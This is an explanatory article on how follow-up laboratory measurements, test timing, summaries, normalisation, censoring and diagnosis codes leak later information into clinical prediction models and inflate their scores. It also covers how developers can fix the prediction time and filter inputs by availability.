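# Shortcut learning in clinical prediction: how follow-up measurements inflate a model's apparent accuracy, and how to test for it

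## Background: clinical prediction from laboratory records, and what a shortcut is

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that estimate something about a patient from hospital records. They may estimate a risk, such as the chance of dying during the stay or of developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), or a measurement, such as the result a blood test would give. Developers build many of these models by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit what happened to many past patients, as shown in their records. Laboratory results are a common input because hospitals already store them as timestamped numbers.

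A past patient's record includes results that doctors did not yet have earlier in the patient's stay. For example, the file of a patient who went home three years ago contains both Monday's blood test and Tuesday's repeat, but on Monday the doctor had only the first. A model built from complete files may come to rely on Tuesday's result, score well when developers test it on other complete files, and do worse on a ward when only Monday's result is available. This is one case of a wider problem that machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning.

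### From hospital records to a table

In an invented example, a nurse draws a patient's blood at 06:00, and the laboratory reports a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are working less well. A second sample at 18:00 that day gives 1.9 mg/dL.

To build a model, a developer turns records like this into a table. Each row is a patient or a single hospital stay, and the columns hold test values and their times. Stay A below is the invented patient's, and stay B had only one blood test.

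| Stay | First creatinine (mg/dL) | Time | Repeat creatinine (mg/dL) | Time | First potassium (mmol/L) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 06:00 | 1.9 | 18:00 | 4.6 | 06:00 |
| B | 0.9 | 07:30 | (none) | (none) | 4.1 | 07:30 |

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues used a layout of this kind for Lab-MAE, a model that fills in missing laboratory values (*Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders*, 2024). Their records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of deidentified records from routine care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). Version 3.1 of the database covers about 365,000 emergency and intensive care patients and 546,000 hospitalizations from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024).

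The developer then chooses a target for the model to predict. The target can be an event, such as death in hospital, or one of the laboratory values in the table. In the second case the task is imputation, which means estimating a value that is missing from the record. Developers can't check an estimate against a missing value, so they usually evaluate imputation by hiding values they do have. For stay A, the developer hides the 1.4, gives the model the rest of the row, including the 1.9 from that evening, and compares the model's estimate with the true value.

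Before training, the developer splits the rows into two sets, commonly at random. The algorithm uses the larger one, the training set, to adjust the model. The other, the test set, contains patients who were not used in training, and publications usually report the model's score on these patients. The split is meant to catch a model that has merely memorised its training rows.

### Prediction time and follow-up measurements

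Prediction time is the moment when the model must give its output in real use. Only information available by then is legitimate input. Suppose the laboratory rejects the 06:00 creatinine sample because the blood has clotted, and the doctors want an estimate for their 08:00 round. The model can use the patient's age, results from earlier admissions, and any other test results already back that morning. The 18:00 creatinine is not legitimate input because nobody has taken that sample yet.

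The 18:00 result is a follow-up measurement, meaning a repeat of a laboratory test that comes after the one the model has to predict or, if the model predicts an event, after prediction time. If the 08:00 task were to estimate the patient's risk of dying, for example, the 18:00 creatinine would still be a follow-up measurement. Follow-up time is an unrelated term for how long researchers observe a patient after some starting point in a study.

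A laboratory result also has two times. The documentation for MIMIC's *labevents* table of laboratory results distinguishes the charted time, usually when staff took the sample, from the time when the result reached the laboratory system and care providers could see it. The second is the availability time, and it can be considerably later than the first. If the evening creatinine was charted at 18:00 but came back at 19:10, a model running at 18:30 could not have used it.

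### Two ways to score a model

For targets that are numbers, a common score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(y_1 - p_1)^2 + (y_2 - p_2)^2 + \dots + (y_n - p_n)^2}{(y_1 - m)^2 + (y_2 - m)^2 + \dots + (y_n - m)^2}$$

Here $y_1$ is the true value for the first of $n$ patients, $p_1$ is the model's prediction for that patient, and so on; $m$ is the mean of the true values. The top of the fraction is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the bottom is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the mean for every patient. Perfect predictions give 1, predictions as accurate as the mean give 0, and less accurate ones give a negative number.

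If four patients have true creatinine values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.8, and a model predicts 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.3, the squared errors add up to 0.28 and the squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 2.44, so R² is about 0.89. Removing the fourth patient removes the largest error and leaves every prediction within 0.1 of the true value. R² still falls to 0.84, because the three remaining true values are closer together and there is less variance to account for. R² therefore depends on which patients are in the group as well as on how accurate the model is, so a lower R² in one group doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes larger errors there.

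The usual metric for predicting a yes-or-no event is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. If two patients died and three survived, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. A model that ranks five of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be high even if all the model's stated risks are twice as high as they should be.

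Both scores measure performance on the rows and columns the developer put in the test table. If those columns include the evening creatinine, the scores measure how well the model predicts with that result available.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Their simplest example is a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location could sort these pictures correctly. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but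 no better than chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places.

Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule. An ordinary test set could not have exposed the problem either, because a random split puts the same arrangement into both parts. Geirhos and colleagues explain this by narrowing down the set of possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data. Some of those overfit, meaning that they rely on peculiarities of the training examples and fail on the test set. The remaining rules still include shortcuts alongside the intended solution, and telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training data. In the table of hospital stays, a random split likewise leaves the repeat-creatinine column in both the training and test rows, so a rule such as "answer with something close to the evening value" can do well on the test.

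That account concerns the rules a model learns, whereas Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, ask what makes an input a shortcut feature. Their example is a model trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from four hospitals. The infection clouds the lungs, which shows on an X-ray taken at any hospital. But each hospital may also print its own watermark in the corner of the image, and some of the four treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so the watermark also predicts the diagnosis. At a fifth hospital that prints no watermark, only the clouding is still predictive.

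The formal definition uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two variables tend to show a statistical association when an open path connects them. A path is open if, for each collider on it (a variable that two of the path's arrows point into), the analysis has conditioned on the collider or one of its descendants, and if it has not conditioned on any other variable on the path. Bellamy and colleagues call an input a non-shortcut feature if every open path between it and the target is the same in training and in deployment, and a shortcut feature if any of those paths differs. An input with no open path to the target in the training data, such as the number of ribs in the X-ray example, is irrelevant, and the algorithm will discard it given enough data. Shortcut and non-shortcut features both predict the target in the training data, so the algorithm cannot tell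 them apart without knowledge of how the data came about.

Bellamy and colleagues describe their framework as informal, and it does not define how much a path must change before it no longer counts as conserved. This hardly matters for follow-up measurements, because the path disappears entirely. A patient's kidney function influences both the 06:00 and the 18:00 creatinine, so the two values are correlated in the archive, but at 08:00 on the ward the 18:00 value does not yet exist. Bellamy and colleagues mention this as the most extreme case, in which parts of the diagram are present in one setting and absent in the other.

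Under their definition, whether a column is a shortcut feature depends on the model's intended use. A researcher filling gaps in a closed archive has both creatinine values, so the evening result is a good input. The same column is a shortcut feature if the model is meant for the morning round.

### Leakage, and where it overlaps with shortcuts

Data miners had already described a closely related fault, called leakage. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship is absent from the population that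 the researchers want to make claims about, so leakage usually inflates estimates of performance.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Several concern the rows of the table. For example, the same patient may appear in both the training and the test set, or the test set may contain records older than those in the training set. Follow-up measurements belong to another type, illegitimate features, which concerns the columns. A developer can therefore keep every patient on one side of the split and reserve the latest admissions for testing, yet still leave the evening creatinine in the table.

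Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an illegitimate feature comes from a study that predicted hypertension (high blood pressure) using patients' use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. The model would not have that information for a new patient without a diagnosis. If the patient is already known to take the drugs, predicting hypertension is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type further, arguing that legitimacy depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge. They ask researchers to state which features are suitable for the task and to justify the choice.

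Leakage is a fault in the data that developers give a model, while a shortcut is a rule that the model learns, and either can occur without the other. The hospital watermark is a shortcut but not leakage under the narrow definition, which covers only information that would be unavailable at prediction time, because the watermark is already on the image. Under a broader definition, Kapoor and Narayanan class a similar case, in which pneumonia models did not carry over from one hospital's X-rays to another's, as leakage through sampling bias. Leakage can also occur without a shortcut, when a table contains a follow-up measurement that the model barely uses. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of the red cells in blood, are closely correlated, so a model that estimates the morning haemoglobin from the morning haematocrit may gain little from also having the evening haemoglobin.

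The evening creatinine can be both leakage and a shortcut. Its presence in the table is leakage for a prediction made at 08:00, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. A high R² on a table that includes this column doesn't show how much the model depends on it. The model might estimate the morning value almost as well from the rest of the blood panel, or it might predict poorly when the column is empty. Scoring the model without the later measurements distinguishes these cases.

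## How later measurements carry the answer

A column labelled "repeat creatinine" is easy to find and remove, but later information can also enter a table in less visible ways, and some of it isn't a laboratory value. Five routes matter for laboratory data, and several can affect the same table.

### Slowly changing physiology

Later measurements carry the answer most directly when they resemble earlier ones. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in acute kidney injury, creatinine can lag hours to days behind the fall in the kidneys' filtering. A patient's 18:00 value therefore tends to be close to the 06:00 value. If the correlation between the two across patients is $r$, the best straight-line estimate of the morning value from the evening value has an R² of $r^2$. A correlation of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81 from the evening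 value alone.

When a model predicts an event, a later measurement helps because it reflects the patient's condition closer to that event. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* examined an index of abnormal laboratory results in intensive care patients with sepsis. The index from 24 to 48 hours after admission predicted death within 28 days, and the baseline index added nothing once the later one was in the model. The researchers set their prediction time at 48 hours, so the later index was a legitimate input. A model meant to run at admission but trained on both indices would probably rely mostly on the later one, which isn't available at admission.

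### The existence of a repeat test

Suppose a developer deletes the evening creatinine values but keeps a column showing whether each patient had an evening test, with "yes" for stay A and "no" for stay B. This column can still predict how the patients fare, because whether, when and how often staff do a test is related to the patient's condition. This relationship is called informative observation.

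A repeat creatinine test may mean that a doctor was worried about the patient's kidneys, which points to a higher risk. It also means that the patient was still alive and in hospital, which can point to a lower risk. *Baseline and 72-h dynamic laboratory deficit burden for mortality through day 90* reports that in a group of stroke patients in critical care, 39 had died by 24 hours and 148 by 72 hours. None of the 109 who died in between could have had a 72-hour blood test. If a model predicts at 24 hours but its table has a 72-hour creatinine column, any value in that column shows that the patient survived two more days. The study avoided this problem by counting, for each model, only deaths after its prediction time.

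A repeat test may be routine rather than a sign that staff are worried about the patient. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) found that the time since the last test was among the best predictors of the next order, because staff did many tests on a regular schedule. If a ward tests everyone each morning, a repeat mostly shows that the patient is still on the ward.

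### How much the timing of tests predicts

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this effect in the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. The outcome was whether the patient was alive three years after that period. For each of 272 types of test, they randomly picked one of the patient's results from the year, along with the most recent earlier result if there was one. They then compared models given the test results with models given only the tests' timing, which meant the hour, the weekday and the gap between the two tests. Both kinds of model also used age, sex and race.

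Simply having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types. For 211 of them it went with lower survival. The other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests common at routine check-ups, went with higher survival. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 types in which either one improved on age, sex and race. White blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, show how large the effect can be:

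| White cell count | Circumstances of the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low / high | 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low / high | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night, or twice within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Agniel and colleagues measured the gap between a test and the one before it, so staff could have known it when they took the sample. In the table of stays A and B, the gap is between the first test and the later repeat, which may be just as predictive but is not yet known at 06:00.

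The comparison is limited because the models were deliberately simple, considered one type of test at a time, and covered a population that mixed hospital inpatients with outpatients. Early-morning tests came disproportionately from inpatients, although this explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. More recent work suggests that timing matters less when a model has many test results. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a 2025 study, predicted death in intensive care over a 12-hour horizon. A model given only measurement frequencies and rates of missing data reached an AUROC of 0.76. A model given the measured values reached 0.85, and combining the two gave 0.86, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

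Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, left out test results altogether. They trained neural networks on about 42.9 million hospital stays, using patients' demographics, details of the admission and the hospital's charges for the first day. The charges listed which tests, drugs and procedures a patient received, but the data contained no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared their scores with published models built from full records:

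| Outcome | AUROC, charges model | AUROC, full-record benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Models that use follow-up measurements may base their predictions partly on what clinicians already suspect. For example, doctors order a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, when they think a patient may be having a heart attack. The order alone therefore marks the patient as high-risk.

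The comparison is only approximate. The benchmark data came from two hospitals and the charges from 973, and many patients' first-day charges covered much less than the benchmark's 24 hours. Demographics and admission details alone accounted for most of the charges model's performance, so clinicians' decisions explain only part of its 0.89. The remaining gap is also substantial. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the charges model ranks them wrongly about 11% of the time, compared with about 5% for the benchmark.

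Neither study shows how much of a test's predictive power comes from its value and how much from the decision to order it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that this cannot be determined from a single dataset without further assumptions about how ordering depends on the value. Every patient has a creatinine level, but the record contains it only for those whom staff tested. Many different sets of levels among the untested patients would fit the same records but imply different answers, an ambiguity that measuring everyone would remove.

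### Summaries, gap-filling and normalisation

Developers often condense the results from a period, such as the first day in hospital, into a few columns. If the period runs past prediction time, these columns contain later values. For stay A, the creatinine summaries would be:

| Summary | Using results available by 08:00 | Using the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Last value (mg/dL) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Mean (mg/dL) | 1.4 | 1.65 |
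| Number of tests | 1 | 2 |

This table assumes that the 06:00 result was back by 08:00. In an imputation task, where the model has to estimate that result, the whole-day summaries can reveal it exactly if the developer calculates them before hiding the 1.4. The model can multiply the mean of 1.65 by the number of tests, two, to get 3.3, then subtract the last value of 1.9 to recover 1.4.

Filling in missing values can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer wants a creatinine value every six hours and fills in the missing noon value by drawing a straight line between the 06:00 and 18:00 measurements. The result, 1.65, includes half of the rise between them. A model that predicts at noon whether creatinine will rise then has part of the answer in its input.

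Filling gaps with a patient's own average also mixes earlier and later results. *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) predicted the survival of intensive care patients from laboratory tests in their first 24 hours. For its comparison models, it carried each patient's last result forward and filled any remaining gaps with that patient's mean for the test. A gap before the first potassium result would therefore be filled using later ones. This was legitimate because the predictions began only after the 24 hours had passed. If another developer reused the same rows to make predictions at hour six, the model would be using results from later in the day.

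Normalisation, which puts different tests on a common scale, can also leak later values into earlier ones. One method subtracts a patient's mean from each result and divides by that patient's standard deviation. Stay A's two creatinine values have a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the morning 1.4 becomes −1. For a patient whose creatinine falls from 1.4 to 0.9, the mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is again 0.25, so the same morning result becomes +1. The sign therefore indicates whether the evening value will be higher or lower. Using a mean and standard deviation calculated across the training patients would give both morning results the same normalised value.

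### Unequal observation windows

A table can also reveal the outcome if its rows cover different lengths of time. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common leak in which developers use data from admission up to the event for patients who had the event, and from admission to discharge for everyone else.

In an invented example, patient C develops sepsis on day 3, and patient D never does and goes home on day 9. Both have a creatinine test every day. C's row summarises three tests and D's summarises nine, so a model can tell them apart by the number of tests. The last value is also misleading, because C was falling ill when it was measured and D was well enough to leave. On the morning of day 2, when the model would be used, both patients have had two tests and neither is about to go home.

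Lasko and colleagues list time since admission as another variable that leaks in this way, along with events that usually come near discharge, such as weaning a patient off a ventilator. Checking that every input comes before the event being predicted wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the results in C's row come before it.

### Acquisition dates and follow-up time

The last route is through follow-up time, the period over which researchers observe a patient, and it needs no later measurement in the table. Suppose researchers want to predict kidney failure within five years of a blood test, and their data end in December 2024. They can count a patient tested in 2022 as a case if the kidneys fail in 2023. But if the kidneys haven't failed by the end of 2024, they can't tell whether failure will occur within the five years. If they leave out patients whose outcome is unknown, every remaining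 patient from 2022 is a case.

Suppose the laboratory switched to a new creatinine method in 2021 and began reporting two decimal places instead of one. The second decimal place has nothing to do with patients' kidneys, but in this table it would perfectly identify those whose kidneys failed, and a model could learn this without a date column.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this administrative-cutoff leakage in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*. Censoring means that observation stops before researchers know the full outcome, and it is administrative when the cause is a fixed end date for the study or data collection. In a simulation where the inputs contained information about the date but not about risk, two of their three kinds of model still reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 for five-year prediction.

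They then tested the effect on 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between 2013 and 2020. A model trained on outcomes from the original follow-up, which ended in August 2020, had a five-year AUROC of 0.86, but ranking the mammograms by date alone, with later ones as higher-risk, gave 0.96. The researchers then extended follow-up to August 2025 and trained the same type of model on the same images. The new model's AUROC was 0.68, and ranking by date gave 0.55. The drop from 0.86 to 0.68 reflects changes both in which women counted as cancer-free and in what the model learned.

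For a five-year prediction, Xu and colleagues recommend at least five years of possible follow-up after the most recent input. They point out that a date can be a real predictor if the risk itself has changed, for example because of new treatments.

### Why training does not separate these signals

Training adjusts a model to minimise its average error on past patients. For a laboratory value, developers often use the squared error, as R² does. This calculation doesn't depend on when an input became available or why someone measured it. If the evening creatinine reduces the error more than the rest of the blood panel does, the model will rely on it more. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that minimising error does not distinguish signs of clinicians' judgement from signs of the patient's condition. This applies equally to linear regression and neural networks.

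Neural networks may also favour inputs with a simple relationship to the target, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to sort the pictures. Four standard image networks used only the digits, and shuffling the vehicles between pictures made no difference to their predictions. One of these networks could sort the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

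In another experiment, networks could reach 95% accuracy using one simple input, or 100% using any one of several complex inputs. They relied on the simple input and stayed at about 95%, but reached 100% when the researchers removed it. An evening creatinine would count as simple in this sense because it has a nearly straight-line relationship with the morning value.

Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets and only conjectured that their findings apply more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later found a similar bias on more realistic images, but in small networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that "simple" has no agreed definition. The bias is also not inevitable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used the same kind of task and shifted networks between relying on the digit and relying on the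 photograph by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. None of these experiments used hospital records.

The amount of training data also affects which clues a model uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. A complex rule is better only when there are enough examples for the reduction in errors to outweigh the added complexity. In tests on coloured digits, colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on the digit's shape when trained on more. But when the images also contained complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, networks trained on large amounts of data used the watermarks instead.

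On this account, collecting more hospital records won't necessarily remove a shortcut. The networks stopped relying on colour because shape was more accurate. But an evening creatinine can be both the simplest and the most accurate predictor of the morning value, and then there is no reason to expect more data to stop the model from using it.

### When the signals are legitimate

Some researchers object to treating signals from the care process as errors. Agniel and colleagues argue that these signals contain real information about patients. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 a.m. has often examined the patient and drawn on experience that the record doesn't otherwise capture. Lasko and colleagues add that human experts also use such clues, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered an image and why.

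This is a good argument for using an order that staff have already placed by prediction time, but not for using a repeat test that nobody has ordered yet or a difference between rows that comes only from how the developer cut the data. Even for existing orders, the argument depends on doctors continuing to test patients for the same reasons.

Groenwold, in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020), illustrated this with 20,000 simulated patients. About half had no result for a test, and whether they had one depended partly on a risk factor that the record didn't contain. The model could use both the result and the fact that it was missing. Groenwold then applied it to new patients under different testing habits:

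| Testing among the new patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same habits as in the training data | 0.699 |
| Everyone has the test | 0.663 |
| A random half have the test | 0.541 |
| Nobody has the test | 0.500 |

The model did better with half the results missing than with all of them present, because the gaps reflected the unrecorded risk factor. Once the gaps became random, it did little better than chance. Groenwold warns that a prediction model can cause such a change if doctors learn which tests affect its predictions and order them differently.

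Whether the signal is useful also depends on what the model is for. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models based on clinicians' actions could help plan staffing and beds, where it doesn't matter that someone already suspects the problem. Advising a doctor about an individual patient is harder. If a doctor orders a test for a suspected serious condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out, while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order. Yang and colleagues stress that correct timestamps don't resolve this, since the order was already in the record at prediction time. High accuracy among patients whose doctors have already acted doesn't show that the model would work before anyone suspects a problem, which is when hospitals want a sepsis warning.

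## Deciding which measurements the model may see

Whether a model may use a measurement depends on when it has to predict and what the prediction is for, so a developer has to settle both first. The developer then lists every input, finds out when each one became visible in the record, and sorts it into one of three classes: does not exist yet when the model predicts, visible because clinicians suspected something, or visible routinely.

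### Fixing the use and the prediction time

The task "predict death in hospital" is too vague to settle which inputs are legitimate. Yang and colleagues ask developers to specify the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates. A usable version might be to estimate, at 08:00 on the first morning, each adult patient's risk of dying during the stay, so that doctors can decide whom to see first. The developer can then check whether the doctors could have had each input by 08:00 that morning.

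The prediction also has to come early enough to tell staff something new. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, warns that when the prediction time is too close to the event, strong inputs detect an outcome that staff already know about. Its example is predicting death just as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The guide suggests a broader outcome, such as death or any contact with palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. A useful prediction would then have to come before the start of palliative care as well.

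### Draw time and availability time

Yang and colleagues ask developers to distinguish when a sample was drawn, when the laboratory produced the result, and when the result became available. MIMIC-IV records only the draw time and the storage time, and the storage time serves as the availability time.

In the invented example, suppose the laboratory system stores the 06:00 creatinine result at 07:15 and the 18:00 repeat at 19:10. The developer wants one model that predicts at 07:00 and another that predicts at 08:00, and can select results by measurement time or storage time.

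| Result | Drawn | Stored | Model at 07:00, filter by draw time | Model at 07:00, filter by storage time | Model at 08:00, either filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First creatinine, 1.4 mg/dL | 06:00 | 07:15 | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Repeat creatinine, 1.9 mg/dL | 18:00 | 19:10 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Filtering by draw time gives the 07:00 model a result that doctors won't have for another 15 minutes. The two filters keep the same results at 08:00, so a developer who checked only the 08:00 model would not notice the fault. The evening repeat is the larger problem, and both filters remove it.

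*EarlyDx* (2026) measured the effect of the choice of filter. In this benchmark, built on MIMIC-IV, a model lists an emergency patient's diagnoses when staff decide to admit the patient. The main version selects results by the time of the blood draw or scan. Selecting by storage time instead removed 2.7% of laboratory results and 19.3% of radiology reports, and changed the model's predictions for 11.7% of visits. The F1 score, which combines the share of listed diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model lists, fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

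The loss is modest, and the laboratory results may account for little of it, because the researchers changed both kinds of data at once. But the share of results affected depends on when the model runs. If a ward takes most of its blood samples at 06:00, a model that runs at 07:00 could lose most of that morning's results under the stricter filter.

Filtering by storage time can also fail when a result is later corrected. Yang and colleagues point out that the final values in a database cannot stand in for the values visible earlier. Suppose the laboratory reports 1.4 at 07:15 and corrects it to 1.6 at 09:30. If the database keeps only the corrected number under the original time, the filter gives the 08:00 model 1.6, which was not available until 09:30.

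### Leaving out the last two hours

A simpler safeguard is to exclude recent results. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-IV to estimate 18 blood values for every hour of an intensive care stay. Nine came from blood gas tests, which include oxygen and carbon dioxide, and nine from the basic metabolic panel, which includes creatinine, glucose and potassium. When estimating a value for a given hour, the model could not use any of the 18 values from that hour or the hour before. It could use blood results from earlier hours, and other data, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, up to the current hour.

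For an estimate in the hour from 08:00, the two-hour rule excludes blood results timed from 07:00 onwards and allows the 06:00 creatinine. For an estimate in the hour from 07:00, it also excludes the 06:00 creatinine. Both answers match the storage-time filter in the table above, but the two methods can disagree when a test is slow or fast. If staff drew a sample at 06:50 and the result came back at 08:20, the two-hour rule would allow that result at 08:00, before anyone could read it. It would also exclude the result of a sample drawn at 07:05, although staff could read it at 07:20.

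The rule is also meant to exclude other results from the same blood sample. Mamandipoor and colleagues wanted to imitate the moment when staff are considering a new test, before any blood has been drawn. Estimating haemoglobin from the haematocrit in the same tube is a different problem. In the earlier example of the clotted sample, however, the model could legitimately use the rest of the morning's results because only the creatinine had failed. The exclusion removes few earlier values of the same test, since the median time between measurements was eight hours.

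### Three classes of input

The model may not use an input that does not yet exist at prediction time, whether for training, for testing or to calculate any other column. Such inputs include a repeat test that nobody has ordered and the result of a blood test that the laboratory is still processing at 07:00, when the prediction is made.

Other inputs are available at prediction time but exist because a clinician was already worried. The model may use them, but any claim that it warns clinicians earlier needs a separate test on predictions made before clinicians began to act.

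The remaining inputs are visible and routine. They would be in the record regardless of what clinicians suspected. Examples include the patient's age, results from earlier admissions, and a blood panel that the ward runs for everyone each morning.

For the model that predicts death at 08:00 on the first morning, an invented list might look like this:

| Input | Visible from | Class at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
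| Age and sex | Admission | Routine |
| Creatinine from the ward's 06:00 round | 07:15 | Routine |
| Lactate, which a doctor ordered at 05:30 because the patient looked unwell | 06:10 | Prompted by suspicion |
| Order for a blood culture, to look for bacteria | 06:20 | Prompted by suspicion |
| Result of that blood culture | Two days later | Not yet in existence |
| Repeat creatinine | 19:10 | Not yet in existence |
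| Total length of stay | Discharge | Not yet in existence |
| Diagnosis codes for this stay | After discharge | Not yet in existence |

The blood culture appears twice because the order and the result are separate pieces of information with separate times. The same type of test can also belong to two classes. A creatinine from the 06:00 round is routine, but an extra one at 03:00 probably means that someone was worried, so the developer should classify individual measurements rather than whole columns where possible. If a ward measures lactate in every patient with a fever, the test reflects the ward's rule rather than a particular doctor's concern. Where the record doesn't show why staff did a test, it is safer to assume that suspicion prompted it.

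Deleting the columns that list orders won't remove all signs of clinicians' suspicion. Yang and colleagues note that a worried team may also take the patient's pulse and blood pressure more often. Treatments can reveal suspicion too, and Lasko and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for sepsis, which show that someone already thinks the patient has it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that clinical notes can even describe events that haven't happened yet. A note from 07:30 that reads "for transfer to intensive care this afternoon" passes any filter on timestamps, but a model that uses it to predict the transfer is only repeating the doctors' plan.

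### Columns without a time of their own

Some columns describe the whole stay and carry no timestamp, so they can't be filtered by time. Diagnosis codes are the best-documented example. Hospitals assign them from a standard list, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), mainly for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after discharge.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well diagnostic codes alone (no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs) predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. They trained the models on earlier admissions and tested them on later ones, with no patient in both sets. Three common types of model reached AUROCs of 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, higher than those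 of published models that used much more of the record.

The most influential codes explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by about 113, and one for palliative care by about 98. These codes record that the patient was dying or that staff expected death. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the front of the eye, is less obviously related to death, but it ranked 17th in importance in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death.

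They then reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models from MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

The AUROC of 0.97 doesn't show how inflated the scores in those 37 studies are. A study may have used only codes for long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors usually know about on the first day, and its score might barely change without those codes. The review also covers only MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, where documentation is often poorer, but have no evidence for this.

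A live model can't be restricted to codes flagged as present on admission, because hospital staff add the flag after they assign the code. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided nobody has edited them since. Timestamped diagnoses from a problem list are also safer, but MIMIC doesn't include them.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance, selecting data by storage time, and asking clinicians and data specialists what each timestamp means. They also propose that every paper include a short variable availability statement giving the source and timing assumptions for each class of variable and how these fit the intended use. For the 08:00 model, it might read: "Laboratory results come from the hospital's results table, and we included those stored by 08:00. Diagnosis codes come only from admissions that ended before this one began. We excluded length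 of stay because it is unknown until discharge." A reviewer could check each claim against the code.

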